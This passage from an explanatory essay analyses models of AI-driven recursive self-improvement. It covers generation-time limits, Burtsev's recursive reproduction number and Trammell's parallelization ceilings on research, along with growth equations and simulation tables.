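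In the other case, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the technology level A. This does produce a singularity after about 100.6 years. But A has risen by only 69 after 50 years and by 516 after 100 years, seven months before it becomes infinite. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to its growth rate at any level of technology people could reach.

### How long the continuous models can fit

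Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that each generation in Solomonoff's model also needs three months to manufacture new chips, however fast the researchers are. After four years, when computer speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are only four times as fast as at the start. They are 1,000 times as fast after six and a half years. From then on, their speed doubles about every three months, which means it grows about 16-fold a year.

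Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, technology levels off as it approaches some limit. This sequence assumes that each generation improves technology by a constant percentage. If that percentage kept rising, growth would keep accelerating even at the minimum generation time.

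A continuous model can therefore describe the acceleration well, but it overestimates growth once generations stop getting shorter. For AI, this could happen fairly early. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make software progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks, but they note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more.

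At that pace, a model that took three months to train would have to be at least 64 times as good as the previous one, unless most of the improvement came without a full training run. Chan and colleagues mention that companies can get around this problem by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that a new model reaches a given level of capability sooner. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

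When there are several sectors, their loops have different generation times. Suppose the software loop has a gain of 0.8 and takes half a year, while the loop through better chips has a gain of 0.4 and takes three years. Together they exceed the threshold. If these delays are the only ones, the logarithm of AI labour eventually grows at the rate g that solves

0.8 e^(−0.5g) + 0.4 e^(−3g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.15, or 16 percent a year. If both loops took half a year, growth would be 44 percent a year. The slower chip loop therefore has a large effect on the pace of the explosion when software alone is below the threshold.

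Time lags and limits on parallel research don't make fast progress unlikely. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace. He also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems useful, because published measures of progress combine how much each generation improves with how long it takes.

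### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic spreads if each infected person infects more than one other person on average, and the generation time determines how fast it spreads. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research. The recursive reproduction number is

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is the percentage by which research productivity would rise if AI became 1 percent more capable and every benefit reached the next generation. χ is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. σ is the percentage by which research productivity falls because 1 percent more progress has used up some of the easier ideas.

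With a = 1.2, χ = 0.75 and σ = 0.6, R_AI is 1.5, so a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. If χ fell to 0.4, R_AI would be 0.8, and the effects of each improvement would fade. A company could cross the threshold by getting better at testing and using what its AI systems produce, even if the systems were no more capable.

In the software-only loop, if AI does all the research, a 1 percent improvement in software raises research output by λ percent but also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. So χa = λ, σ = β, and R_AI = λ/β, which is r. If AI does only a share f_S of the research, R_AI is f_S r_S, the loop gain derived earlier. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related condition, which also reduces to r > 1 for the software-only loop.

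Burtsev's model also includes a delay, τ, before an improvement speeds up research. If R_AI is above one, a small lead over the previous path grows at a rate that approaches

(log R_AI)/τ

as the pace of research rises. With R_AI = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. This agrees with the stepwise software loop, in which each generation multiplies the logarithm of A by r. More chips or researchers can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher R_AI can raise the limit.

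Acceleration can end even if R_AI is initially above one, because σ can rise as easy improvements run out. In Burtsev's simulations, capability has a fixed upper limit, and R_AI eventually falls towards zero. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence halfway to this limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way. The table shows how long AI takes to reach each point. The delay is six months in every row with feedback.

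| Highest R_AI during the simulation | Years to halfway | Years to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys about general AI, but no data determine the strength of the feedback, so the dates are only illustrations. In the simulations, feedback can still speed up progress considerably over a limited range without reaching the threshold. Feedback that stays well below it brings the 80 percent level forward by 22 years. In the third row, R_AI exceeds one only slightly and temporarily, but progress to the 80 percent level is almost four times as fast as without feedback.

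Several companies can also exceed the threshold together when none does so alone. As with research sectors, the spectral radius of a matrix replaces the single number. The matrix's entries measure how much each company's progress helps the others. In one simulation, three companies that learn a lot from one another go from the halfway point to 80 percent in 2.8 years. Three companies that are more secretive take 6.1 years, although they put 25 percent more effort into research. Slowing each company's internal feedback might therefore not be enough if ideas spread easily between companies.

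### How many researchers can work at once

A minimum generation time doesn't limit how much technology can improve in each generation. In the earlier example with F(A) = A², technology improves 1,807-fold in one generation and more than three-million-fold in the next. Such gains may be impossible if they have to come from ever more researchers working in parallel.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team doing the same work produces only another copy of the same blueprint. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents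 on one project.

Usable research effort is then either the amount of research input available or the amount that parallelization technology can handle, whichever is smaller. In a simple version with the notation used here,

dA/dt = min(N, P)^λ A^(1−β)

where N is the number of AI researchers and P is the largest number that can usefully work at once. Trammell thinks that P has usually been high enough in the past, so a shortage of researchers was the more important constraint. Automation could reverse this by making N grow much faster than before.

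Unlike the ceiling P, a λ below one still allows enough researchers to achieve any speed, although each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. Trammell gives the example of doubling the productivity of a robot factory. If this normally takes a year, λ = 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools might make such speed possible later, so the ceiling is not a permanent limit on progress.

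The difference matters when the number of researchers jumps. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Suppose the company now has 2,000 researchers and λ is 0.5. With two million, a thousand times as many, progress would be 32 times as fast. If only 100,000 could usefully work at once, progress would be only seven times as fast, and buying chips to run more researchers would not help.

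*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the idea that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most parallelizable tasks first. Each further increase in their number would then help less than a constant λ implies, and if λ fell quickly enough, total progress would have a ceiling. The paper also calculates that AI could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade, but its formula uses a constant λ, so this figure could be considerably too high if λ falls as the number of researchers grows.

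The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate also depends on λ. With their value of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but increase the time needed for a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 32.

### Trammell's three cases

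When parallel research is limited, whether growth explodes also depends on how fast parallelization technology raises that limit. If the technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the earlier results still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to allow exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

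For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5 (so r = 2), and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software, A, the ceiling starts to bind when software is growing at a continuously compounded rate of 100 percent a year.

| The ceiling P rises in proportion to | Growth equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, or faster | dA/dt ∝ A^1.5 | Singularity after 2 years |
| A^0.75 | dA/dt ∝ A^1.25 | Singularity after 4 years |
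| A^0.5 | dA/dt ∝ A | Growth stays at 100 percent a year |

If the ceiling rises more slowly than A^0.5, growth slows down. In general, when the ceiling binds and rises in proportion to A^ψ, the reproduction number is ψr instead of r. For growth to explode, ψ therefore has to be greater than 1/r. (This corresponds to Trammell's second case if we measure the technological frontier by the research needed to keep progress steady, which rises as A^(1/r).)

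In Trammell's model, an r below one for AI software still rules out a software-only explosion, but an r above one no longer establishes that one would occur. With r = 1.2, near the middle of recent estimates, an explosion would require the ceiling to rise at least 0.83 percent for each percent of progress in software, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. First, parts of an experiment or training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner requires something like faster chips. This constraint also contributes to generation time. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and choose which directions to pursue.

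AI systems may be much better than people at coordinating. Each new copy can start with everything the others have learned, without years of training, and copies can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to raise the limit on parallel research a great deal, but only once. Copies of the same system also tend to have the same blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

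The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, not their ability. Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers could also become more intelligent or more varied in how they think, and that the argument doesn't limit progress from these sources. The argument is therefore strongest against models in which better software only means more copies of the same researcher, as in most of the models discussed here.

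To measure the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and a fixed period to work on it. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they change that group size. The fixed period also helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

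The three cases depend on how fast the ceiling rises as AI improves. One trial would measure only the current ceiling, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several generations of AI. Because a small model takes little time to train, they would probably learn more about coordination than about the long training runs that may limit work on the largest models.
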